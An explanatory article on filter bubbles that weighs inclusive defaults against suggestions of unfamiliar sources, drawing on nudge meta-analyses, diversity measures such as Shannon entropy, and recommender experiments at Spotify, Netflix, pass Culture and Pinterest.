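# Inclusive defaults and suggestions of varied sources as remedies for filter bubbles

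## Filter bubbles, defaults and suggestions

A filter bubble is the narrowed selection of content that a person receives because a search engine, social network or news app tailors what it shows to that person's past behavior. The American writer and activist Eli Pariser coined the term and popularized it with his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which dealt with personalized Google searches and Facebook feeds. Researchers and companies have since tried two design remedies. A service can change its default, which is what it shows or does when the user makes no choice, to include outlets, viewpoints or kinds of people it would otherwise leave out. Or it can keep the selection as it is and add a suggestion, which is an offer, label or message inviting the user to try an unfamiliar source, and which the user can ignore.

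Recommender systems do this tailoring by predicting which items a user will want and putting those first. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) describe a common design that combines several methods. One picks items similar to those the user consumed before, another picks items that similar users consumed, and a third adds the newest material. The system then adjusts the mix based on what the user opens. A reader who opens a few football stories may therefore see more football and have fewer chances to open anything else, which makes their record look increasingly like a football fan's.

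### How common the narrowing is

Researchers disagree about the evidence for filter bubbles and echo chambers. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues, 2022), a literature review for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. It also concluded that echo chambers, closed groups whose members repeat a shared view to one another, are much less widespread than people commonly assume. By contrast, *Understanding Echo Chambers in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of studies published between 2019 and early 2025, concludes that recommender systems do produce both filter bubbles and echo chambers.

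Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 studies in *A systematic review of echo chamber research* to find out why the results diverge. They point to differences in how researchers measure the phenomenon, and to regional, political, cultural and platform-specific biases. Some of the results may not actually conflict, because a recommender's list can be a filter bubble even when the person using it still gets varied information from television, colleagues and other sites.

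Users also help narrow what they see. Stewart, Cichocki and McLeod (2022), in *A Perfect Storm for Epistemic Injustice*, describe a feedback loop in which people choose friends and groups from lists drawn up by an algorithm, which then uses those choices to draw up the next list. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) describes people who seek a bubble as shelter from hate speech or persecution. It does not treat bubbles as a problem in themselves, though they can leave people without common ground.

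Users' own choices can narrow what they read. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited the logs of one mobile news app from January to June 2026, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. Among the 251 users with enough data on every measure, clicks were more concentrated on a few topics than the recommendations were. The day's recommendation list contained the clicked article in 11.29 percent of cases, compared with 9.13 percent for a baseline drawn from the same day's candidate articles. Many clicks came instead through headline modules, category tabs, notifications and other parts of the app.

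Taste may not explain the whole gap, since breaking news, habit and the app's layout could each produce it, as Park acknowledges. The audit also covers topics and publishers, not political viewpoints, and the logs do not record whether users looked at the list. Still, on this app the recommender's list was broader than what people went on to read, and fixing only the list would not have affected most of the traffic.

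### Why defaults stick

Retirement saving is the standard example of a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) recounts a 2001 study in which 86 percent of new employees joined their company's retirement plan when enrollment was automatic, and 50 percent when they had to sign up, although the options were the same. An inclusive default applies this idea to content, so people who change no settings get a selection built to include groups, outlets or viewpoints that are usually missing. Pinterest, for example, balances skin tones in its image results. A feed that works without a profile of the user changes the default in another way.

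A suggestion is like a bookseller's handwritten card under a novel, recommending a writer the customer may never have heard of. The card leaves the shelf unchanged, and the customer can easily ignore it. Online versions include a button that offers another view of a story, and a widget that researchers in the Balance project built to tell readers how politically balanced their news reading was.

*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article by Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson in the magazine Behavioral Scientist, gives three reasons why people keep defaults. They take the preset option as implied advice from whoever set it, keeping it takes less effort than switching, and they dislike giving up an option once they regard it as theirs. The four researchers, who reviewed 58 studies of defaults, expected defaults to work better when more of these reasons applied,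 but found only partial support for that.

Inattention is another mechanism, since many people never notice that they had a choice. A researcher quoted on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science remarked that people rarely look past the first handful of search results and very rarely reach the second or third page. Inattention is probably the most important mechanism for a feed or a search page, because almost everybody starts at the top and nobody feels that they own a particular item.

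White also describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82 percent of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, and 42 percent did when the default was not to donate. When participants had to choose with nothing preset, 79 percent chose to donate. Compared with this active choice, the default in favor of donation raised the rate by only 3 percentage points, while the default against it lowered the rate by 37. If news choices work the same way, which is an open question, a narrow default could keep users from the variety they already want.

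### How large the effects are

Columbia Business School reports that defaults shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations across the 58 studies, which had 73,675 participants. That is a large effect by the standards of behavioral research. But White notes that recent work has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent across situations than early results suggested.

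Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice that forbids nothing and leaves prices roughly the same. Research on nudges has a serious problem with publication bias. Journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, so the average of the published results is too high. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They combined models that estimate how likely each kind of result is to be published with models that test whether small, imprecise studies report suspiciously large effects, and gave most weight to the models that best predicted the data.

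| Kind of nudge | Published average (d) | Corrected average (d) | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Structure (how the options are arranged) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Information (what people learn about the options) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

A change of default fits best in the structure category, where Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the corrected average for structure rose to 0.23, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.49. A label that describes a source is closer to the information category, where the corrected average was zero with or without this restriction.

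The corrected averages depend heavily on the method of correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that they assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. With the curve centered near zero, the models imply nearly as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. Since 91 percent of the observed estimates are positive, the models also imply that a great many negative results went unpublished. The same data would also fit a lopsided distribution in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The data alone cannot show which distribution is right. Among nudges that work in the intended direction, the corrected models still imply an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44. Maier and colleagues themselves found wide variation between studies and accept that some nudges may work.

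Much of this argument does not apply to trials with a complete record. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the results of 126 randomized trials by two government nudge units, covering 23 million people, and *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how they compared these with the academic literature. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for those of the government units. Data Colada, a blog by behavioral scientists, found that the academic figure drops to 6.4 points without one doubtful study about the price of organic bananas. The government trials consisted mostly of letters, reminders and simpler wording, and DellaVigna and Linos left changes of default out of their main analysis. The 1.4-point average is therefore a fair first guess at the effect of a suggestion, but it is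 little help in estimating the effect of a default.

Newer evidence leans the same way. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) found that such interventions had no average effect after correcting for publication bias. A review of attempts to change food choices, summarized in Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge*, covered 78 nudges, and only the 12 that altered the default had any effect. Twelve is a small number, and results about food may not apply to news. There is reason to expect more from defaults than from suggestions, but no figure that feed designers could safely use.

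### From what exists to what changes in a person

Once an employee enrolls in a retirement plan, money leaves each paycheck without any further decision. Feed users, however, make a new decision at every item, and they can scroll past whatever the default has put there without changing a setting. An inclusive default can therefore guarantee that varied items appear on the screen, but not that anyone opens them.

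Inclusive defaults and suggestions of varied sources can fail at any of four stages: what is available, what the service shows, what the user chooses, and what changes in the user. If a catalogue holds few podcasts by rural speakers, no ranking can show many. If the service shows them and people skip them, people have been exposed to more varied sources without listening to them. People may also finish an unfamiliar source without changing their views.

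Researchers use "exposure diversity" for the variety of items shown to a user, which is the second link. Consumption diversity, at the third link, is the variety of items the user opens, saves, plays or reads. Usage differs, though, and Helberger and colleagues note that debates on media policy have applied "exposure diversity" to what audiences select. Park's audit shows why the distinction matters, since a platform could truthfully report a varied list while its users read about two topics.

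To compare the two, researchers need a number for variety. A common choice is Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the study of communication. If a share *p* of the articles comes from each outlet, the entropy *H* is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the outlets and the result is in bits. Take ten articles from two outlets. If nine come from one and a single article from the other, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The larger outlet contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the smaller 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, which makes 0.47 bits. With five articles from each, both contribute 0.5 × 1 and the total is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two outlets. Entropy measures how unsure one would be about the source of an article drawn at random. With nine out of ten from the same place a guess is nearly safe, and with an even split it is a coin toss.

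Suppose a news app shows equal numbers of articles from a familiar outlet and another outlet, and a reader opens five, four of them from the familiar one. Exposure diversity is 1 bit and consumption diversity is 0.72 bits. Part of such a gap can be an artifact, because a few clicks can't cover as many topics as a long list. To correct for this, Park repeatedly drew random samples from each user's recommendations, each with as many items as the user had clicks, and compared them with the clicks. The differences in diversity shrank, but the clicks were still more concentrated, by 0.082 on an index that adds up the squares of the topic shares and reaches 1 when everything falls under one topic.

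Entropy measures only the variety of labels, and no amount of sampling will fix this. Two outlets that print the same agency report word for word still score a full bit, as do two columnists from opposite parties who went to the same school and live on the same street.

### What the variety is for

The right measure of variety depends on its purpose, and Helberger and colleagues describe three purposes drawn from democratic theory. On the liberal view, variety serves individual choice, so the designer should offer settings and alternatives and measure user satisfaction. The deliberative view aims at informed debate between citizens who disagree, so opposing arguments should be brought together. The adversarial view holds that powerful interests dominate public debate and that a recommender should deliberately favor critical and minority voices, even if that makes it less neutral. In 2018,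 Helberger and colleagues found the liberal aim in many commercial systems but knew of no working service outside research that explicitly pursued balance between viewpoints. Field experiments in the following years began to fill that gap.

They also considered the worry that a service which steers people toward variety interferes with their freedom. They replied that freedom requires good options as well as an absence of interference, and that media services already steer readers toward particular stories and advertisements. But they distinguished between tools that make people aware of their reading habits, which leave them to reconsider their preferences for themselves, and defaults, which they think actively change preferences. Defaults therefore need more justification, though they also seem more likely to work. The British House of Lords was stricter, concluding in 2013 that measures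 to promote diversity should apply only to what media supply, not to what people consume.

Stewart and colleagues argue for variety in who speaks, as distinct from variety in what they say. They start from the premise that people in different social positions know different things. They use the term "situated ignorance" for gaps in a person's knowledge that come from a dominant social position. For example, someone who has never faced discrimination at a school gate may not know that it happens there, or how. Other people could fill the gap by sharing what they know, if the person hears and believes them.

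Their example is a young mother called Anna. A friend sends her a link to a popular blog about motherhood, and she likes it. Facebook then shows her an advertisement for the robot vacuum cleaner that the blogger praised, and another for a concealer, which she buys. More such blogs and posts follow. Over time, nearly all the mothers in her feed are white, straight, thin and well off, and other ways of being a mother start to look "off" to her. Queer mothers, poor mothers and mothers who face racism disappear from her feed, although Anna never chose to exclude them and no single post was false.

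On this account, Anna learns little about other mothers and also loses sight of the fact that her own view is partial, because everything on the screen agrees with it. When a mother in a different position does speak up, Anna is less ready to believe her, so she still doesn't learn what she was missing. A feed could carry a lively argument over sleep training and still have this defect if everyone in the argument lived like Anna. It would lack differently situated speakers, people whose position or experience differs from the user's or from that of the people the service usually shows.

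Anna is an invented case, and Stewart and colleagues do not measure how often feeds narrow in this way or how this affects trust. Their argument gives a reason to look for such effects. Stewart and colleagues are also doubtful about leaving the remedy to users. A person can choose to follow different people, but the algorithm would still decide whose posts appear first, and few people know enough about the algorithm to see the need.

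### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Whether adding other mothers to Anna's feed would help depends on why she does not hear them now. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that are often confused in public debate, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, often by accident. Filter bubbles are one variety, and a circle of like-minded friends or neighbors is another. Nguyen imagines someone whose contacts are all intelligent and reliable professors of aesthetics. Such a person would hear everything about new opera but, because the contacts cover too little else, might miss that the country was sliding into fascism.

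In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders. They may encounter many opposing views, but the group has discredited the people who hold them. Often the group has also predicted the criticism. If a leader tells followers that the newspapers will call them liars, each hostile article confirms the prediction and strengthens their trust in the leader. Nguyen stresses that members can reason sensibly from what they believe, but they are mistaken about whom to trust.

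Experiments can test this distinction. Exposure to missing voices should pop an epistemic bubble, because the person inside has no prior reason to dismiss them, but in an echo chamber it should do nothing or make matters worse. Inclusive defaults and suggestions both work by exposure. If Nguyen is right, they suit people like Anna, whose feed narrowed without her noticing, but are a poor match for committed partisans, who already know what the other side's outlets print and have reasons not to believe it. Nguyen grants that real groups can combine both conditions, so an average over all users may hide two opposite reactions.

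Pollock, in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* (2024), doubts that even bubbles pop so easily. Her objection concerns understanding, not trust. Hearers always fill in what a speaker leaves out, using background they share with the speaker. "There is milk in the fridge" can mean that there is enough for a coffee or that someone has failed to wipe up a spill. When a philosopher who also climbs posts that she has finally solved a problem, some of her readers think of a research paper and others think of a boulder. Within a bubble such guesses usually succeed, because its members have so much in common. A newcomer's post comes from outside that shared background, so a reader who tries in good faith to make sense of it may still draw the wrong conclusion.

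Online services make this harder. Posts are short and often lack tone of voice, thousands of strangers read them, and few readers ask what the writer meant. Pollock thinks the remedies other philosophers have proposed, such as placing related posts next to each other or making it easier for users to add context, are useful but insufficient. She concludes that a bubble marks the horizon of what a person can make sense of, which people can widen but never leave. They need more explanation for more distant sources. This implies that readers will get more from a default or suggested source just beyond their usual range than from one far outside it, and that a distant source needs an introduction.

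## What personalized podcast suggestions did to listening on Spotify

Most services tailor their suggestions to what people already like because it is good business. Anyone who asks a service to show more variety will therefore hear that it would lose plays, sales or subscribers. An experiment on Spotify in the spring of 2019 measured how much podcast listening depended on tailoring, and how tailoring affected the variety of that listening.

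Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries who had never played or followed a podcast there. From April 18 to May 2, 2019, Spotify showed these users a row of ten shows labeled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For 405,401 of them, a neural network picked the shows by predicting which podcasts they would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of their own gender, age group and country, so their suggestions were partly tailored too. Spotify drew up the lists in advance and did not update them. The row disappeared once a user played or followed any podcast.

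Podcast makers tag their shows with one or more of thirteen categories, such as comedy or true crime. Holtz and colleagues split each stream evenly among the show's tags and calculated the Shannon entropy of each listener's categories. They also measured how much listeners differed from one another:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − cos(*x*ⱼ, *m*)]²

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of each category's share of person *j*'s listening, and *m* is the average of these lists over all *n* listeners. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no category in common, so *D* grows as people's listening differs more from the average.

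| Measure | Popular shows | Personalized shows | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36% |
| Podcast streams per 1,000 users | 77 | 99 | +29% |
| Average entropy per listener | 0.89 bits | 0.79 bits | −12% |
| Difference between listeners (*D*) | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6% |

All of the extra listening came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues used age, gender and account age to estimate who would have listened whether or not the suggestions were personalized, and found that these users played slightly fewer podcasts with personalized suggestions.

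The entropy figures leave out people who played nothing, since they score zero. With them included, average entropy rose by 21 percent because more people listened. But leaving them out makes the two groups harder to compare, because the personalized row drew in extra listeners who may have had different tastes. Among users who would have listened either way, entropy fell by an estimated 11 percent, so the change in who listened does not explain the narrowing.

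A more serious weakness is that the average listener in either group had only about one and a half podcast streams in the two weeks. With so few streams, the score depends heavily on how many tags a show has. A single episode of *World's Best Parents*, which had four tags, scores 2 bits, while an episode of a show with one tag scores 0. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from people choosing shows with fewer tags. The experiment is strong evidence that tailoring gets people to try podcasts, but weaker evidence that it narrows an established listener's habits.

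### Narrower listeners and a more varied audience

Each listener's choices became narrower, while listeners as a group became more varied. To see how both can happen, suppose four people play two podcasts each. With the popular list, each plays one comedy show and one true crime show. Each person's entropy is 1 bit, and *D* is 0 because all four have the same habits.

With personalized lists, the first person plays two comedy shows, the second two true crime shows, the third two sports shows and the fourth two political shows. Each person's entropy falls to 0. But the eight plays together now cover four categories equally instead of two, so their entropy rises from 1 bit to 2. The average list has a quarter of its plays in each category and a cosine of 0.5 with each person's list, so *D* is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

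Aggregate diversity matters to podcast makers because it spreads the audience over more shows. Among the thousand most played podcasts on Spotify, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642. The coefficient is 0 when all shows get equal numbers of streams and approaches 1 when one show gets them all. But a filter bubble concerns what one person receives, and the sports fan in the example doesn't hear more politics just because other listeners do.

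Recommendations can also have the opposite effect. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) tested "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations on more than 1.1 million users of a North American retailer's website. As Holtz and colleagues summarize the results, individual diversity stayed the same or rose, while aggregate diversity fell. This could happen if four shoppers who would each have bought a different product all received the same two suggestions and bought both instead. Each shopper would buy two products rather than one, but the shop would sell only two different products rather than four.

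Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict with the retail study to differences in algorithms, settings and measures, since that study counted products and theirs counted categories. In news, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020) compared an algorithm with a human editor and found that personalized recommendations reduced the variety of what people read, similar to the effect on Spotify. The algorithm also drew less engagement than the editor when it had little data on a reader or when news was breaking.

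### After the experiment ended

While the test ran, users with personalized suggestions also played 10 percent more podcasts from parts of the app outside the row, such as search and their own library. That listening was less varied, with 3 percent lower entropy. Some users may have gone back to shows they had found in the row.

Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until July 17, 2019. The differences in streams, individual entropy and *D* shrank quickly after May 2, and some disappeared. The researchers concluded that a company must keep showing personalized suggestions if it wants lasting gains, and that it can correct course if the suggestions have unwanted effects.

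The follow-up was not a clean test of habit because Spotify briefly removed the row after the experiment, then brought back the personalized version for everyone in late May, in a less prominent place. From then on, the two groups could have converged because the comparison group was catching up. Only the first three weeks or so show what happened without the row, and they suggest that two weeks of personalized recommendations have little lasting effect. If that also holds for suggestions of unfamiliar sources, a service would have to keep making them rather than run a short campaign.

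The effects of recommendations may be harder to reverse when the system learns from what people do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign for a social purpose had lasting effects on engagement, because the recommender inferred people's tastes from their responses to the campaign and changed their feeds accordingly. Spotify's lists stayed fixed during its test, so they could not have created such a feedback loop.

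### What Alibaba and Netflix stood to lose

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a more drastic change on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. In an experiment covering 555,800 customers, Alibaba compared product suggestions made with and without personal data, to estimate what strict privacy laws would cost online shops. Without personal data, the suggestions concentrated on fewer products, and clicks, browsing and the value of sales all fell sharply. Sellers of niche products lost the most.

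Some customers may make up for poorer suggestions by searching for themselves. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* that shoppers who got fewer suggestions in a category they cared about searched that category more and used more specific terms. A fall in clicks on suggestions can therefore overstate the platform's total loss, though this would not explain a fall in total sales.

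*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) also finds that tailoring matters on Netflix. It modeled the choices of two million American subscribers and estimated that recommending the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12 percent and make viewing less diverse, while random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 percent. These figures are model predictions, although the model predicted well how viewers switched between titles in a separate randomized experiment.

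A Netflix experiment from February to April 2025 then tested better tailoring. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared subscribers whose recommender stayed frozen for 60 days with others who received every improvement made in that time. Among some 8.5 million subscribers, the improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 percent and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2 percent. Plays moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. The experiment does not show that anyone's taste widened, because different titles can be of the same kind. It does show that engagement and one form of variety can rise together, even though Netflix designed none of the changes to promote less popular titles.

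### Adding variety without giving up personalization

Despite these losses, a more varied list would not necessarily lose users. A list of bestsellers ignores what the service knows about a person, but a designer who wants more variety can still use that knowledge and change only which promising items appear together. A listener who likes jazz and history might get three jazz shows and two history shows instead of five jazz shows, and all five would still be good guesses.

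The effect also depends on how much of the feed changes. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) simulated social media feeds that mixed tailored and random posts to estimate how often users prone to sharing toxic posts would share them. When 60 percent of the feed was random, the change in sharing came mainly from how these users behaved on the platform. Reduced use became the main cause only when at least 80 percent was random. This is a simulation of one group of users, but it suggests that the drop in use from replacing a whole feed is a poor guide to the drop from replacing part of it.

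Variety can still be expensive. The French government gives young people credit for books, cinema, concerts and other culture through an app called pass Culture, and it wants them to try things they do not already know. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, added a step that chose 60 varied items from the 1,000 that best matched each user. The method, a determinantal point process, gives a set of items *S* a score of

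Σ log *q*ᵢ + 2 log Vol(*S*)

where *q*ᵢ is the item's predicted appeal to the user. Vol(*S*) is the volume spanned by the items when each is an arrow pointing in a direction that reflects its description. Similar items point the same way and span little volume, so a set scores well when its items are both appealing and unlike one another. Sets with higher scores are more likely to appear.

In a ten-day test with about 400,000 users, this step raised the novelty score, which measures how new the suggestions were to the user, by 12 percent. The share of suggestions that users clicked fell from 0.54 to 0.34 percent, a drop of 37 percent. A version that ignored predicted appeal at this step reduced clicks by 46 percent and added hardly any more novelty. The trade-off therefore depends on how the method weighs appeal against variety, and Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give appeal more weight.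 The novelty score covers only what the app showed, so it measures exposure diversity and not whether users booked something new to them, such as a first visit to the opera.

Clicks also don't fully measure what a service loses. *WatchLens* (2026), a small study with 1,000 short videos, found that people watched for longer when each video led to similar ones. When the videos were more varied, people went back to the main feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate.

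### Do varied users stay longer?

Companies might accept fewer clicks now if variety kept people from leaving later. The best-known evidence for this also comes from Spotify. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) maps songs so that those that often share a playlist are close together. It calls listeners whose songs cluster "specialists" and those whose songs are spread out "generalists". Unlike entropy, this measure distinguishes someone who plays two Beatles songs from someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

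Among people who played similar amounts of music, generalists, who listened to a wide variety, were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Generalists on the free version were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. People usually listened to a wider variety when they chose for themselves than when algorithms chose for them.

These are correlations, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. People who love music may both explore widely and keep paying for it, in which case steering less devoted listeners toward more varied music would not make them stay. The paper's one-week experiment does not settle the question because it did not measure whether listeners stayed. It found that ordering songs in playlists by relevance instead of popularity raised plays by 26 percent for specialists and 10 percent for generalists.

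*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of experts from 15 online platforms, who routinely expect this kind of confusion. For example, people with more free time use a service more today and are also more likely to be using it next year. Adjusting for such differences often fails. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, standard statistical methods applied to ordinary user data often gave wrong estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes in the wrong direction.

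Randomized tests of variety are better evidence, and several suggest a benefit. Sigerson and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment published in 2018 that made home page recommendations more varied for over four months. The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the effect grew over time. *Graph Exploration Matters* (2023) reports that a more varied video feed on the Chinese app WeChat increased time spent and the share of users who returned each week.

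Newer results from the short-video app Kuaishou are harder to interpret. *ConAlign* (2026) reports a 0.069 percent rise in daily users and slightly more variety with a new way of training the recommender to correct for biased data. The new training could have kept people coming back by improving the suggestions other than by adding variety.

Timing may explain part of the contrast with pass Culture. According to the experts, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its final effect on a social network's daily users. They also agreed that short-term and long-term effects are rarely opposite, so a 37 percent loss of clicks is a warning. But they listed changes to signals of quality or relevance among the exceptions.

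Pinterest, the image-sharing service, reported such a reversal in April 2026, in a post by its engineers reproduced on enggist. When they removed the step that keeps the home feed varied, users saved more images on the first day, so a one-day test would have favored the removal. But by the second week the effect on saves had turned negative, and sessions became shorter. The engineers add that the usual feedback loop then narrows the feed further.

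## Balancing the skin tones and body types shown on Pinterest

A feed can also be narrow in the people it shows. Pinterest's users browse and save images, and clicking on one brings up similar images, which Pinterest calls Related Pins. These suggestions are the most heavily used part of the service. Until 2023 the system chose them largely by visual similarity. Someone who clicked on a summer dress probably wanted other summer dresses, but the software compared whole pictures, including the skin of the person wearing the dress, so a dress on a light-skinned model led mostly to more light-skinned models.

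*Designing Inclusive Platforms*, a study by Madhav Kumar, Pedro Silva and Ashudeep Singh, documents the pattern in Pinterest's own records. When users clicked an image showing the lightest skin, most of the suggestions also showed it. Only clicks on images showing the darkest skin led to a fairly even mix. On average, about 16 of the first 20 suggestions showed lighter skin. The study opens with a message from a 17-year-old who had to type "black" whenever she wanted to see people of color. Because the narrowing came mostly from the image just clicked, it could affect even a user with no history on the service.

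Pinterest's first remedy, in 2018, was a filter that let people pick a range of skin tones when they searched for beauty ideas. Pinterest's Omar Seyal told Quartz that users had been asking on Twitter why searches for hairstyles brought up only white women (*Pinterest introduces filter by skin tone to make its search more inclusive*). A filter helps only those who find and use it, and they have to reapply it for each search. Pinterest then started to balance the search results themselves. Sandler (2023) notes in *Pinterest's new body technology aims to increase plus size representation* that the balancing applies whether or not a user has asked for it, which makes it an inclusive default.

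### How the system builds a balanced list

A computer vision model sorts images of people into four ranges of skin tone, which Kumar, Silva and Singh call lightest, second lightest, second darkest and darkest. They call the two darker ranges "deeper" skin tones. An image with no visible skin gets no label. Pinterest labels the images and does not try to infer the skin tone or ethnicity of the person looking at them.

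*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) explains how Pinterest uses the labels. The first stage, retrieval, cuts billions of images down to between a hundred and a thousand candidates, and the second, ranking, puts them in order. Balancing at the ranking stage is a form of re-ranking, and it can only use the images that retrieval found.

Pinterest began with a simple method that splits the ranked candidate images into four groups by skin tone, then repeatedly takes the best remaining image from each group in turn. The method ignores how much appeal is lost at each step, so an image that is a poor match is still shown if it is the best one left in its group.

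Pinterest's second method was a determinantal point process, which the pass Culture app also used. Physicists use it to describe particles that repel each other. For two images with similarity *s* and qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂, which reflect their predicted appeal, the score is

(*q*₁*q*₂)² × (1 − *s*²)

This is the determinant of a two-by-two matrix with *q*₁² and *q*₂² on the diagonal and *q*₁*q*₂*s* in the other two entries. Suppose the system has already selected an image of quality 1 and has to select a second.

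| Second image | Quality | Similarity to the first | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Different | 1 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Different and less appealing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.61 |

The less appealing image easily beats the close match, and would until its quality fell below about 0.45. Pinterest's version bases similarity on the range of skin tone in the picture, so it can vary the models without also favoring dresses that look nothing like the one the user clicked on.

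For a whole list, the logarithm of the score is

2*θ* Σ *u*ᵢ + log det *S*

where *u*ᵢ is the appeal of each image as predicted by the ranking model, and *S* is the table of similarities between all pairs. Quality in the example is *e* raised to the power *θu*. The engineers choose *θ*, which sets how much appeal counts. Doubling it would turn the quality of 0.8 into 0.64 and lower the pair's score from 0.61 to 0.39. With a very high *θ* the list is simply ranked by appeal, and with a very low one the method behaves much like dealing from four piles.

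There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 images out of 1,000, so the system cannot compare them all. Instead, it adds one image at a time, always taking the one that raises the score most. It compares each candidate only with the last few images chosen, since users mind repetition less when similar images are far apart.

### What the engineers found before 2023

Silva and colleagues tested both methods on other parts of Pinterest. They measured variety as the share of lists with all four ranges near the top. On Related Products, which suggests items for sale, dealing from four piles raised this share by 270 percent in a ten-week test in the fall of 2020, and engagement did not change. In March and April 2022 they replaced that method with the determinantal point process. Variety fell slightly, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5 percent, and the share of users who bought something rose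 by 1.3 percent.

In the first test, engagement held steady under the simpler method. In the second, a method that took account of appeal got more clicks and saves with nearly the same variety, so the simpler method had been missing some good matches.

Changes to retrieval raised variety more in the first home feed shown to new users than on Related Products. On Related Products, the engineers reserved places among the candidates for the best matches in each range. This raised variety by 8 percent among the candidates but by only about 1 percent in the lists that people saw. In the home feed, fetching more images and choosing evenly among them raised variety by 63 percent.

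Pinterest applies its balancing method only to requests about subjects such as fashion and beauty, because a search for sofas, for example, has no skin tones to balance. Silva and colleagues also did not apply it to the home feeds of established users, reasoning that people expect those feeds to follow their own interests.

### The experiment on Related Pins

Kumar, Silva and Singh tested balanced Related Pins for four weeks from March 28, 2023, in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. A random half of the users in the test got balanced suggestions whenever they clicked on a fashion image, and the rest got the usual ones. The analysis covers a random sample of these users, 319,448 with balanced suggestions and 319,235 without.

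The share of lists with all four skin-tone ranges in the first 20 places tripled. In the study, deeper-tone images' share of impressions (images shown) rose 33 percent, from about 4 in 20 to about 6 in 20 after rounding. Lighter skin still made up more than 70 percent of what people saw, even with the balanced list.

The researchers measured engagement mainly by how many suggested images each user saved. They preferred saves to clicks because saving an image takes a deliberate decision. Total saves rose by 0.5 percent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Saves of deeper-tone images rose by about 15 percent, or 16 percent when the logarithmic estimate is converted exactly. The largest increases, of more than 25 percent, were for dresses, outfits for special occasions and women's styles.

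The claim that overall engagement stayed stable is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for total saves runs from a loss of about 3 percent to a gain of about 4 percent, so the experiment rules out a collapse like the one in pass Culture's clicks but not a modest loss. A 3 percent loss would matter to a company of Pinterest's size, and it is far larger than the gain in viewing that Netflix got from two months of improving its recommender.

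Other measures showed no sign of harm. Users came back on as many days and found something to save in as many lists. They hid slightly fewer images, though that difference could be due to chance. Images in the balanced lists had been saved about as often in the past as those in the usual lists, so the system had not filled the extra places with unpopular pictures.

The variety of what people saved also increased, with Shannon entropy across the four ranges rising by 15 percent. The study gives the scale as 0 to 2, which is correct for logarithms to base 2, but its formula uses the natural logarithm, for which the maximum is 1.39. The error does not affect the percentage increase, because changing the base multiplies every score by the same factor.

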